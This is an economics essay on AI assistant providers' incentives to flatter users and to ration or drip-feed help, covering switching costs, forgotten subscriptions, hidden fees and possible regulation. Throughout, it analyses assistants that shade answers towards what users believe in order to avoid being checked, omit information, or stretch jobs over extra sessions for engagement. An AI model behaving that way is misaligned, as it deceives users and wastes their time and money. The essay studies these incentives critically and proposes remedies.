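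The two studies can both be right if people like flattery only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one. The tasks also differed, since people discussing a quarrel have their self-respect at stake, while someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide about as much flattery as users want.

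### How checking can produce flattery

A provider may have a reason to flatter users even if they don't enjoy it. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), the provider only wants its assistant to seem as reliable on the user's subject as its advertising suggests. Users judge its reliability from the answers and any checks they make.

Suppose a user expects a repair to cost $100, but the assistant finds evidence pointing to $200. If the evidence were as reliable as advertised, it would deserve 80% of the weight and the answer would be $180. On this subject it deserves only 50%, so the honest answer is $150. A reliable assistant tends to give answers further from what users expect because it has good reason to trust its evidence, and a less reliable one can imitate this by exaggerating. Under the paper's formulas, the less reliable assistant's best answer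 is about $163 if the user never checks and about $155 if the user checks every answer.

The direction can change if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Checks tend to expose a less reliable assistant, so the provider gains from keeping some answers close to what the user already believes. In the example, the assistant might flatter the user by saying $130 instead of $150, because the user is less likely to check the lower figure.

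The same reasoning could apply to omissions. A tenant who expects an ordinary lease may accept an assistant's list of two unusual clauses but take a list of six to a lawyer, who might find mistakes in the list. If the assistant is less reliable on leases than advertised, its provider may keep the tenant longer by leaving some clauses out. This would be rationing if the provider could profitably have given the full list. This extension is speculative because Cheng and Reshidi model a single numerical answer rather than a list.

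### Praise and missing help

Users are probably quicker to resent having help withheld than being flattered, because flattery can be pleasant and people rarely enjoy waiting for the rest of a set of repair instructions. OpenAI's decision to reduce teasers suggests that users' irritation can matter to a provider. If people want some flattery but no delay, competition should reduce visible withholding more effectively than flattery.

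Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also provides some evidence on how users react when a chatbot leaves out useful information. Their more flattering chatbot raised a typical argument against the participant's leaning in about 15% of conversations, compared with 26% for the ordinary chatbot, so its users got less of the information that might have changed their minds. Yet they rated it only slightly lower, and nearly as many wanted to use it again. A provider that left out such arguments to save money or keep users coming back would have lost few users.

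Participants had no list of the arguments they didn't receive. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering chatbot as objective about as often as they did the critical one. Good ratings may therefore show only that users didn't notice a problem.

Experience with an assistant helps users deal with flattery more than with omissions. Users who know that an assistant tends to agree with them can take its praise less seriously, and Conlon and Schwardmann think many already do. But users can't make up for information they never received.

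## How easily can users leave?

A user who notices an assistant dragging out its repairs may still stay with it, because explaining the household accounts to a new assistant could take an evening. Economists use the term "switching cost" for the money, time or accumulated context a user loses by moving. A provider can treat its users worse than a rival would and still keep them, as long as the difference doesn't exceed that cost.

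### Bargains, then rip-offs

Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, models two firms that compete for the same customers over two periods. By the second period, customers would lose something by switching firms, so each firm can charge its own customers more. This makes customers worth winning, so firms lower their first-period prices to attract them. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs".

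Suppose an AI plan costs any provider $10 a month to serve, users need it for two months, and switching providers after the first month takes $6 worth of trouble. In the second month the provider can charge $16, because a rival's $10 plan plus $6 of trouble is no better. Competition for that $6 profit lowers the price of the first month to $4. The user pays $20 in total, the same as if switching were no trouble. According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition.

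Drip-feeding makes this worse for the user. Suppose the provider keeps the second month's price at $10 but sells the user $4 of extra sessions, which cost $2 to serve and take up $2 worth of the user's time. The user again loses $6, but the provider gains only $2, so competition lowers the first month's price only to $8. Over the two months, the user's total cost, including time, is $24 instead of $20. The extra $4 is wasted, half on computing and half on the user's time.

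A provider would earn more by raising its price than by rationing help, but it usually advertises the same price to new and long-standing subscribers. An assistant that remembers its users could treat the two groups differently at the same price, giving new users complete help and long-standing users help a little at a time. New users' reviews would then not describe the help they would get later.

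The early bargain may also be smaller than the simple example suggests. Klemperer points out that customers expect a firm with many customers to charge more later, so a price cut attracts fewer of them, and prices can end up higher in both periods. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) gives another reason, which is that customers who expect to switch at the right moment don't try hard to find the best first offer. Suppose finding a plan that is $5 a month cheaper takes an evening that the customer values at $20. A customer who plans to switch in two months expects to save only $10, so they don't bother. If they put off switching for two years, they pay $120 more.

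Klemperer (1995) explains in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* that the threat of new entrants also affects whether a firm prefers to win customers or exploit the ones it has. The number of language model developers rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). The many new users and rivals have given providers good reason to be generous, but that may change as the market matures.

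### How many extra sessions a user will accept

If a rival needs k sessions to answer a question, and starting again with it is as much trouble as s sessions, a user will accept at most k + s sessions from the current assistant. For example, if the rival needs two sessions, as in the earlier case, and starting again is as much trouble as three, the current provider can take up to five sessions, or fewer if the answer isn't worth five to the user.

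Half-finished work can lower this limit. Once an assistant has corrected three of six formulas, the user can give the partly repaired spreadsheet to the rival, which may then need only one session, lowering the first assistant's limit to four sessions. But if the work is a long discussion that the user can't easily pass on, the rival has to start from the beginning, and restarting becomes more trouble with every exchange.

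Regular users have much more to gain by leaving, because they move once and benefit on every later problem. With N problems still to come, the limit for each becomes k + s/N. For the user with 30 problems a month, a restart that takes as much effort as three sessions raises that limit by only a tenth of a session. A provider that took five sessions per problem instead of two could keep this user for even a month only if moving were as much trouble as 90 sessions. It may be that much trouble, since regular users also accumulate the most context. They can also postpone the move every month, because one more month of delay never seems to matter much.

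### Trying several assistants and relying on them

Someone who already uses several assistants can move a self-contained job from one to another in a minute. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked 170 active users which assistants they had used in the previous six months. They had used 2.83 on average, and only 17.6% had used one. The paper concludes that switching costs are negligible, but it infers this from how many assistants people use and didn't measure how much effort switching takes. It also recruited respondents through technology forums and professional networks, and about 80% of them used AI daily or almost daily.

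A larger survey suggests that users move between assistants less freely. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the country's AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants as their main one for different kinds of task. In every age group, users relied on an average of 1.4 to 1.6 assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%.

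Even people who rely on two assistants may never compare them. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those doing coding tasks. Someone who programs with Claude and does the household accounts with ChatGPT doesn't know which one fixes a budget faster. But if they become suspicious, they can easily test both, so their s is close to zero for anything that fits in one file.

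People who never try a rival assistant may also underestimate it. Zou found that 41% of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Some of that gap must come from people choosing an assistant they already trust. If the rest comes from experience with the assistant, a provider that finishes jobs faster has to persuade people to try it before they can see that it is better.

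Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT subscribers how they would react to a 25% price rise. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would move to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents were a small group of enthusiasts. Rationing that raised the cost of each solved problem by 25% would probably drive away fewer of them, because they wouldn't be notified of it.

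### When developers could switch and don't

Businesses that build software on AI models can switch providers more easily than consumers in one respect, because they usually store the conversation themselves and send it to the model with each request instead of relying on the provider's memory. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers call hundreds of models through one interface and switch between them by changing a setting.

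Use on OpenRouter shifts quickly between models and providers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60% of the platform's tokens, although none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

But much of this movement is between models from the same provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals' models barely fell. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without an obvious fall in use of any competing model. Demirer and colleagues compared use in the 20 days before and after each launch, so they would have missed customers who took longer to move, and other events in those weeks could have affected the figures.

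An earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), reports that developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite Claude's higher price and lower score on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and solved 60% of the problems without its reasoning mode, while Gemini cost $1.25 and solved 73%. Developers may have valued something the test didn't measure, preferred the brand, or worked with tools designed around Claude. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* adds that trying out a new model may be expensive even when swapping it in is easy.

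Developers react only moderately to price even when they can get the same model elsewhere. Several companies may host one downloadable model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that raises its price by 1% loses about 1.1% of its use. Buyers of memory modules on Pricewatch were far more sensitive to price. However, hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, when some customers may need longer to respond. If a visible price difference shifts so little use in a day, an unmeasured difference in how completely models help is unlikely to shift much.

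Firms also concentrate their spending. In data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, the share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly more than half two years later. But most firms that used several models used one for over 90% of their work, which suggests they were experimenting with the others. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models in this period, so a firm with two models might still have had only one provider.

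A firm that spends $100,000 a year on AI can afford to run a sample of its work through a rival's model and count the completed jobs. That wouldn't be worthwhile for a consumer on a $20 plan. But the firm may have hundreds of instructions written for one model, and it has to retest them all before it switches. Switching is hard for the firm mostly because it takes engineers' time, while consumers are held back mostly by habit and by what the assistant remembers about them.

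### What the old assistant knows

An assistant that stores a user's preferences and past projects can skip questions a new one would have to ask. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this makes users dependent, since leaving means losing the stored history and teaching another assistant from scratch. They don't measure how much users lose, which must vary widely. Retyping "vegetarian, two children, uses Excel" takes seconds, but explaining an accountant's year of decisions about how to treat each client's expenses could take days.

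Rival providers have an interest in reducing how much context users lose when they switch, because that loss keeps customers away from them. Since October 2025, Anthropic has let Claude users import memories from other assistants. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers, then pastes the result into Claude. Google has added an import tool to Gemini that also accepts chat histories. Such tools make switching easier for people whose context fits into a summary. They help an accountant less, because the old assistant's summary may leave out the exception for one client that took an hour to explain.

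Exporting everything takes more effort. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) concedes that downloading personal data and paying for a model to process it may be too much for most users, but treats both as engineering problems that will shrink. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI agents can do the work of moving, so users remain tied only by context they can't export and by the need to coordinate with other people.

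Coordination matters most at work, where an employee acting alone can't move the firm's shared files and instructions to another assistant, and often doesn't choose the assistant. In Zou's survey, 28% of people using paid Copilot plans had bought their own, while the rest got theirs from an employer or school. Among people using paid ChatGPT plans, 79% had bought their own. The OECD warns that companies selling several digital services can bundle AI with them or make their own assistant the default. It also expects worries about the security of AI agents to favor such bundles, since a firm may hesitate to give a second provider's agents access to its systems.

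Workplace plans don't necessarily let providers get away with rationing help, though. The person who signs the contract may care about the cost per finished task, and a firm on a flat fee doesn't lower its bill by tolerating delays that take up its employees' time. The danger is greater when the buyer knows the price but doesn't see the delays employees face.

Habit keeps people with an assistant even when they have nothing to transfer to another. Zou asked users to rate the reasons for their choice of assistant out of 5, and even the group that rated habit lowest, people who mainly used Claude, gave it 3.3. Awan and colleagues suggest that users become attached to the first assistant they try. In their study, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.8. But the second group had only 39 people,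 and they may simply have been harder to please.

### The price of moving a long history

Developers who send a long history with every request can calculate the cost of switching. Their current provider has usually cached the history and charges little to read it again, while a new provider would charge the full price to process it.

Lu and colleagues measured the cost of switching by sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had already cached them and a Qwen model that hadn't. The first request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as the cached DeepSeek request for 10,000 tokens and about 26 times as much for 200,000. The gap came from losing the cache, because sending the same history to Qwen was 44% to 47% cheaper than sending it to DeepSeek without the cache.

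Processing the 200,000-token history is also cheap, at about three cents at Qwen's list price or 60 cents at the $3 per million tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet charged. The developer pays this once, and the new provider can then cache the history too. If the user is a consumer with a flat subscription, the rival pays instead, and the cost is small compared with the $170 the customer may be worth.

Delay was a bigger obstacle in the experiment. With the longest history, Qwen took 71 seconds to begin its first answer, while DeepSeek, which had the history cached, took 1.5 seconds. Most of Qwen's delay wasn't caused by moving, since it still took 41 seconds once it had cached the history. Lu and colleagues compared only two providers, so prices and waiting times could be quite different for other pairs. But if a history is hard to move, it's probably because the user can't get it out of the old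 assistant in a usable form, rather than because of what the new one charges to read it.

### Subscriptions that people forget

Some customers stay because they never get round to leaving. *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), by the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, examined this using payment-card records for ten popular services. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber has to enter the new number to keep the service, and so has to decide whether to stay. Retention fell sharply in the months when cards were replaced, although the services hadn't changed. From this, the paper estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. These estimates would be too high if some subscribers wanted to continue but were put off by having to enter the new number.

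The study didn't cover AI assistants, but AI plans renew automatically in the same way. Suppose a user subscribes for $20 to settle a single dispute with a landlord. If the user has a 20% chance of noticing each later charge in time to stop it, they will pay four more fees on average after the dispute is over. That brings in $80 at no cost to the provider. In the earlier example, spreading the advice over several months added only about $15 per customer, and each instalment would bring the user back to the app, where they might remember to cancel. A provider with forgetful customers may therefore earn more by helping them fully at the start and letting them forget to cancel.

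Inertia has the opposite effect on customers who keep using the service. For the heavy user with 150 problems a month, switching to a weaker model raised the monthly margin from $5 to $14, but earned the provider more overall only if monthly retention stayed above 72%. Suppose the weaker model made another 30% of such customers want to leave each month. If they all left, retention would fall from 90% to 60%, and the provider would lose money by switching. If only half of them left, retention would be 75%, and the provider would gain.

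User inertia does less to make drip-feeding profitable under a flat fee, because with regular users drip-feeding is profitable only if it raises retention. Inertia can reduce the number of annoyed users who leave, but it can't make users more loyal than they would be with full help. Under a usage price, drip-feeding brings in extra money every month, so slow departures make it more attractive.

### A model that anyone can run

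Users can also leave the commercial assistants altogether by switching to open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and run. In late 2026, the best of these were roughly three months behind the best closed models.

The three-month lag of open-weight models hardly matters for fixing a household budget. If a free or cheap model can do that in two sessions, it limits how far any commercial provider can ration help, just as any other rival would. Open-weight models are no alternative for problems that only the newest models can solve, so the limit there depends on the few companies that make those models. This fits Smolin's prediction, in the interview with TSE, that the least demanding users will leave first.

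Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to only 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Either the benchmarks don't measure something users care about, or buyers distrust open models or want more support than comes with them.

Consumers use them even less. Only about 10% of Zou's respondents had used DeepSeek's assistant in the previous month, and fewer than 1% made it their main one. Ease of access seems to matter. In Awan and colleagues' survey, users of DeepSeek, which offers a ready-made app, rated it 3.8 out of 5, the same as ChatGPT. Llama users, who mostly reached the model through other companies' software, rated it 3.0, though the survey included only 21 of them.

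Someone who runs a model on their own computer pays the running costs themselves, so nobody profits from making them need another session. A company that hosts the model and charges by the token does profit from extra sessions, but users of some models can choose among more than 20 competing hosts. But changing hosts doesn't remove behavior the model learned in training. Llama 3 70B tried to befriend users more often than any other model tested in *DarkBench*, and it would presumably still do so on a user's own machine.

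## Would disclosure or other rules correct it?

A government could require AI providers to disclose that they ration help, even when no competitor would gain by exposing it. If every user understood the disclosure, providers could no longer profit from hiding the rationing. But disclosures rarely reach everyone, and people who miss them can pay more than they did before.

The economist Botond Kőszegi, who also worked on the price-floor model, gives an example in which educating half the naive buyers raises what the others pay from $50 to $75. Suppose a product costs $50 to supply, and sellers collect $50 in hidden fees from each naive buyer. While everyone is naive, competition pushes the visible price down to zero and each buyer pays $50 in total. If a campaign then teaches half of them to avoid the fee, sellers collect an average of only $25 in fees, so the visible price rises to $25. Educated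 buyers pay only that, while the rest pay $25 plus the $50 fee. If the campaign had reached everyone, the visible price would have risen to $50 and all buyers would have paid that.

### When a campaign reaches too few people

Partial education can also leave users worse off as a group, as in the $13 example, where users wasted more effort avoiding top-ups. Suppose that plan has 100 users, 70 of them naive, and a campaign that educates 20 of the naive users raises its price to $15. Those 20 now bear a total of $19 each instead of $23, but the other 80 each pay $2 more, so the 100 users together lose $80 a month.

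A campaign that educates 35 users works much better because it leaves only 35% of users naive, below the 40% needed for shrouding to be profitable. Providers then reveal the top-up, sell it for $4 and charge $16 for the plan. Everyone pays $20 and nobody wastes effort, but users who were already sophisticated lose the $3 subsidy they used to get from naive users.

Kosfeld and Schüwer (2011), in *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education*, add firms that can guess which customers are naive. A bank might offer a cheap fund to customers with a finance degree and an expensive one to everybody else. The table uses the numbers behind one of their charts, with the highest add-on price scaled to $10. Avoiding the add-on takes $2 worth of effort, firms classify 70% of each type of customer correctly, and a campaign educates 40% of naive customers.

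| Naive share before and after | What firms do before | What firms do after | Wasted effort per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% → 9% | Reveal a low price to some | Reveal it to everyone | $0.51 → $0 |
| 30% → 18% | Reveal a low price to some | The same | $0.42 → $0.49 |
| 50% → 30% | Hide a high price from everyone | Reveal a low price to some | $1.00 → $0.42 |
| 70% → 42% | Hide a high price from everyone | The same | $0.60 → $1.16 |

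The education campaign reduces waste only where it pushes firms into a more open strategy. Customers who learn from it always gain if firms were hiding anything, but those who were already sophisticated lose, as do most of those who stay naive. The later version of the paper, *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* (Kosfeld and Schüwer, 2017), concludes that education is unlikely to make banks disclose everything and will more probably lead them to treat sophisticated and naive customers differently. An AI provider could do this more easily than a bank, since it reads every request and could complete the task for anyone who writes like an expert.

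Drip-feeding makes educating users more worthwhile, because the extra sessions waste computing and time, worth $5 per naive user in the earlier version of the $13 example. Suppose a user can avoid the extra sessions by adding a sentence to each request, which takes 50 cents' worth of effort a month. Educating 20 of the 100 users then saves $4.50 each, or $90 in total. But the price of the plan still rises by $1.40 for everyone, so the 50 users who remain naive are worse off.

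It's hard to reach enough people through disclosure. Kosfeld and Schüwer cite an investment experiment by James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian in which over 80% of participants didn't take substantial fees into account, even when the researchers made the fees plain.

### Credit cards, tickets and text messages

A 2009 US law on credit cards both limited what banks could charge and required them to tell customers more, which allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. It banned fees for exceeding a credit limit unless the customer had agreed to them in advance, and it restricted other fees. It also required monthly statements to show the cost of paying only the minimum each month and the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years.

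Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied 160 million credit card accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The CARD Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards. Fees and interest on the two had moved in parallel before the law, so the researchers attributed the later difference to it.

The fee limits saved cardholders an estimated $11.9 billion a year. Customers with credit scores below 660 saved about $58 per account, and the rest saved about $8. The new statements saved at most $57 million, about 0.5% as much. They raised the share of accounts paying at the three-year rate only from 5.3% to 5.7%.

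Banks didn't seem to raise interest or lend less to make up for the lost fees. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that banks recovered none of the fees through interest, although the researchers could not rule out a recovery of as much as 61%. They point out that under perfect competition, banks would have had to recover everything. A limit on a fee lowers customers' total payments only if firms were profiting from the fee and customers were partly overlooking it. The researchers had only two years of data after the law took effect, so they could have missed slower changes, such as banks leaving the market.

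Information had a much larger effect at the ticket website StubHub, where people saw it before they chose. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment from August 2015 with several million visitors. Half saw prices that included StubHub's fees of about 15% from the start. The other half saw the fees only at checkout, and they spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy something, and those who bought spent about 5% more, often on better seats.

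Experience protected people only partly. Among visitors who had been to StubHub at least ten times, showing fees only at checkout still increased spending by 15%. Buyers who saw the fees at checkout were also slightly less likely to leave StubHub over the following year, so the company had little reason to worry about losing them. It had shown full prices since January 2014, but after the experiment it moved the fees to the checkout page for everyone. A federal rule has required ticket sellers and short-term lodging companies to show the full price since May 2025.

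Sellers in online auctions have similar incentives. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010) found in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* that a seller with low shipping charges earned more by disclosing them, and that raising the charges increased revenue when they were hidden. In an earlier eBay experiment described by Newswise, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found that a low opening bid with high shipping attracted more bidders and more money than a high opening bid with low shipping. If disclosure is voluntary, then, sellers with low charges are the most likely to disclose them, although their customers need the information least.

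Alerts can backfire if firms respond by changing their prices. Under government pressure, American phone companies agreed to warn customers who exceeded their monthly allowance. In *Cellular Service Demand*, Grubb and Osborne (2015) used phone bills from 2002 to 2004 to predict what such alerts would have done in those years. They found that once companies had responded by raising monthly fees and offering fewer free minutes, the average customer would have been $33 a year worse off. Customers were already losing $76 a year because they expected their calling to be steadier than it was.

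Grubb and Osborne had data from one phone company. Jiang (2014) used data covering all carriers and estimated that most customers would lose, but that heavy users would gain enough to make the average change a gain. Both results are simulations, so they depend on how well the models predict companies' reactions.

Bank customers may benefit more from low-balance alerts. According to a Boston College Libraries summary (2015), Grubb's theoretical work suggests that these alerts could help customers even after banks change other fees. *Sending Out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at major British banks in which automatic text alerts reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17% to 19%. Automatic enrolment was essential because few customers had signed up for alerts themselves. The alerts came just in time for customers to act, and customers could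 have avoided over half of the overdrafts before the experiments by using cheaper money already available to them.

Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues report in *Sending out an SMS* that people who rarely paid such charges could avoid up to half of them, while heavy users avoided a smaller share and still paid most of theirs. Some heavy users presumably had no other money to move into their accounts.

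These cases suggest that information helps when people get it before they decide and have little left to work out. A ticket buyer sees one total, and a bank customer can move money the same day. To benefit from the credit-card statement, people had to change a habit for three years. A limit on fees required no action from most customers, which helps explain why it had a much larger effect.

### Seven remedies for rationed help

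Rules for AI assistants also have to leave room for useful follow-up questions, like the one about a husband's Valentine's card.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | How a provider could get round it | Effect on useful follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing sessions per solved task | Users can't compare how completely assistants help | Choose easy tasks or count half-repairs as solved | Discourages them unless wrong answers also count |
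| Labelling teasers | Users overlook that help is missing | Leave things out without a hint | Makes helpful offers look suspicious |
| Usage alerts | Users underestimate extra sessions | Count one job as several | Users may skip questions worth answering |
| Independent audits | Users can't judge an answer | Recognise the tester and finish its jobs | Small if some test tasks require a question |
| Easy cancellation | Users stay out of habit | Delay them with special offers | None |
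| Portable memory | Users lose their context by leaving | Export it in a form rivals can't use | A new assistant needs to ask fewer |
| Ban on withholding for engagement | The practice itself | Give another reason, such as speed | Large if the ban covers phrases, small if it covers how providers choose models |

Providers' sessions per solved problem would be best published next to the monthly price, much as StubHub once showed its fees up front with the ticket price. But that number alone would favor assistants that guess. Suppose one assistant asks a clarifying question in 30% of its attempts, which adds a session each time, and solves 90% of problems per attempt. It needs 1.3/0.9, or 1.44, sessions per solved problem. Another never asks and solves 70%, so it needs 1.43. The second assistant scores slightly better, but it gives 0.43 wrong answers for every correct one, compared with 0.11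 for the first. A fair label would show wrong answers per correct answer as well as sessions per solved problem.

A cheaper but riskier rule would make assistants label teasers, which are replies that mention help they haven't given. The easiest way to comply is to drop the mention, which would leave the tenant with four clauses and no hint of the other two. A label could also put users off a harmless offer to draw a chart. It would be more useful to label only replies that leave a request unfinished, although the assistant would then be judging its own work.

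Usage alerts are more promising for drip-feeding than they were for phone calls. The user who pays $0.15 a session and needs 90 sessions to solve 30 problems spends $13.50. If an alert appeared when a job reached its second session, with a button that told the assistant to finish everything, the user would need only 30 sessions and spend $4.50. Even if the provider raised its price to $0.25 to restore its former margin, the bill would be $7.50. A phone customer who makes fewer calls gives up something they wanted, but this user still gets all 30 problems solved and saves $6 of unneeded computing.

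The alert works only if the software recognises that two sessions belong to one job. It should not flag questions whose answers change the result, or people will come to resent those questions. A provider could exploit that exception by phrasing every delay as a question, so an auditor would have to check a sample.

Audits can address answers that only look complete, which alerts and labels can't. The test of 200 problems with two wordings each would cost about $600 in computing per assistant. Repeating it every quarter for 20 plans would cost $48,000 a year, plus the cost of experts. If some problems required the assistant to ask about missing details, it wouldn't lose marks for good questions. Surprise tests through ordinary accounts would make it harder for a provider to recognise the auditor.

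An honest provider could then advertise a result that users have reason to believe. In Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market, sellers could earn a verified badge by disclosing their two hidden charges and not obstructing cancellation. On average, 5.6 of the six sellers held the badge, though the simulated renters were unusually careful readers. An audit still doesn't remove the curse of debiasing, because it can teach users how to get full help from the cheaper plan.

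Easy cancellation helps people who have noticed a problem and would otherwise stay out of habit. But for users with a single problem, it can encourage drip-feeding. In the landlord example, the provider earned about $80 per customer from later fees if the user had a 20% chance of noticing each charge. If reminders and a simple cancel button raise that chance to 90%, those fees fall to about $2. Spreading the advice over several months, which earned about $15 more than giving it at once, is then more profitable than relying on forgotten charges. A cancellation rule may therefore work better together with a rule about completeness.

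Portable memory reduces how far an assistant can stretch a job before a locked-in user leaves. If explaining the background to a rival assistant takes ten sessions and an export cuts that to one, the current assistant can stretch the job by nine fewer sessions. To help someone like the accountant with a year of client decisions, the export has to include what the assistant worked out about the user as well as the original conversations. It also needs safeguards, because one file would contain a lot of private information.

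### Banning the practice itself

A ban is the rule most like the credit-card limits. If it worked perfectly in the version of the $13 example with wasteful sessions, every plan would cost $20 and finish every job. The average total would fall from $23.65 to $20, saving $3.65 per user, compared with an average of 90 cents from educating 20 of the 100 users. Naive users would gain $7.10 each, while sophisticated users would lose $4.40 each because nobody would subsidise their plan any more.

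But nobody can count missing clauses on a bill the way banks can count over-limit fees. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (Yi and Li, 2024), a review of 65 academic works, discusses the same difficulty with dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they didn't intend. Lawmakers struggle to say which designs are wrong, to identify harm that a court would recognise, and to keep the definition from expanding. Yi and Li see more promise in technical solutions built into a design, practical guidelines, and making companies account for their design choices.

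A ban on phrases such as "if you want" would block useful offers of further help, and it would miss replies that leave out help without mentioning it. A more precise rule would cover how providers choose between versions of a model. Suppose one version finishes 80% of jobs in its first reply, and 60% of its users return the next week. Another version finishes 65% in its first reply, and 64% of its users return. A provider that kept the second version would have to show a reason other than the higher return rate. If the provider said that the second version saved computing, a regulator could check whether the extra sessions had used as much computing as the version saved.

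Such a rule needs records of the experiments and people able to read them. It would catch rationing that emerged unplanned in training, if the company had measured both completeness and return visits. A company could avoid the rule by never measuring completeness, so the rule would have to require that measurement too.

Another option is to regulate the default, as the credit-card law did when it required customers to opt in to over-limit fees. An assistant would have to finish what the user had asked for unless the user chose to go step by step, as a cook or pupil might. It could still ask questions it needed answered to do the job. Providers could weaken the rule by pestering people to opt in to step-by-step help when they sign up.

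Minimum standards can also make products easier to compare. An abstract on *Botond Koszegi's Home Page* argues that shoppers with limited attention can study only a few complex products in full, but can browse more of them if a rule limits the harm hidden in secondary features. Firms then have to compete harder. A limit on the total price doesn't have this effect. For AI plans, a basic standard of completeness could let users choose by fee and allowance without testing every assistant, while a cap on the monthly fee would not.

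### What the law covers in December 2026

Most of the relevant laws govern how people sign up and leave, and they don't require a provider to finish a user's task. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies that sell automatically renewing plans online to disclose the important terms, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to add a detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, leaving the 2010 act in force. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims about how it enrolled Prime members and made cancelling difficult.

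Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further on subscriptions. It provides for reminders before payments, cooling-off periods and easy cancellation, although the government postponed these provisions beyond spring 2026. Online sellers in the European Union have had to offer an electronic withdrawal function since June 2026, but it applies only during the period, usually 14 days, when buyers can change their minds. Such rules would help someone leave after discovering that an assistant drags out its help.

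EU data-protection law lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a form another company's software can read. This covers the accountant's personal data in the messages they sent. It generally doesn't cover the conclusions the assistant has drawn from those messages, though these conclusions may be the most useful part of its memory.

Laws on companion chatbots deal with relationships. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), California's law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude customer-service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical assistance, so a spreadsheet assistant would normally fall outside them.

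These two laws deal with safety and with disclosing that the chatbot isn't human. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, and California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. An early draft of California's bill would have required operators to take steps against chatbots encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision. Promising "one more thing" when a user says goodbye doesn't by itself break either law.

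The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban might cover a chatbot that drives a vulnerable person into debt, but not one that wastes two minutes of someone's time on a household budget. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, with a proposal planned for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it before it binds anyone.

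General consumer law applies more directly to incomplete help. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can count as substantial when they affect many people. Drip-feeding is a difficult case because a provider can reply that users could have asked for everything at once. The tenant has a better argument, since he or she couldn't ask for clauses without knowing they were missing. If a provider advertises complete answers while training its assistant to withhold them, the FTC can instead treat the advertisement as deceptive.

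EU law on unfair commercial practices forbids traders from hiding important information that consumers need to make a decision. The Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. Agreeing to another session with an AI could plausibly count too. A regulator would still have to prove that the provider was concealing a systematic shortfall in its help and that users would otherwise have acted differently. Britain has similar rules, and since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking them.

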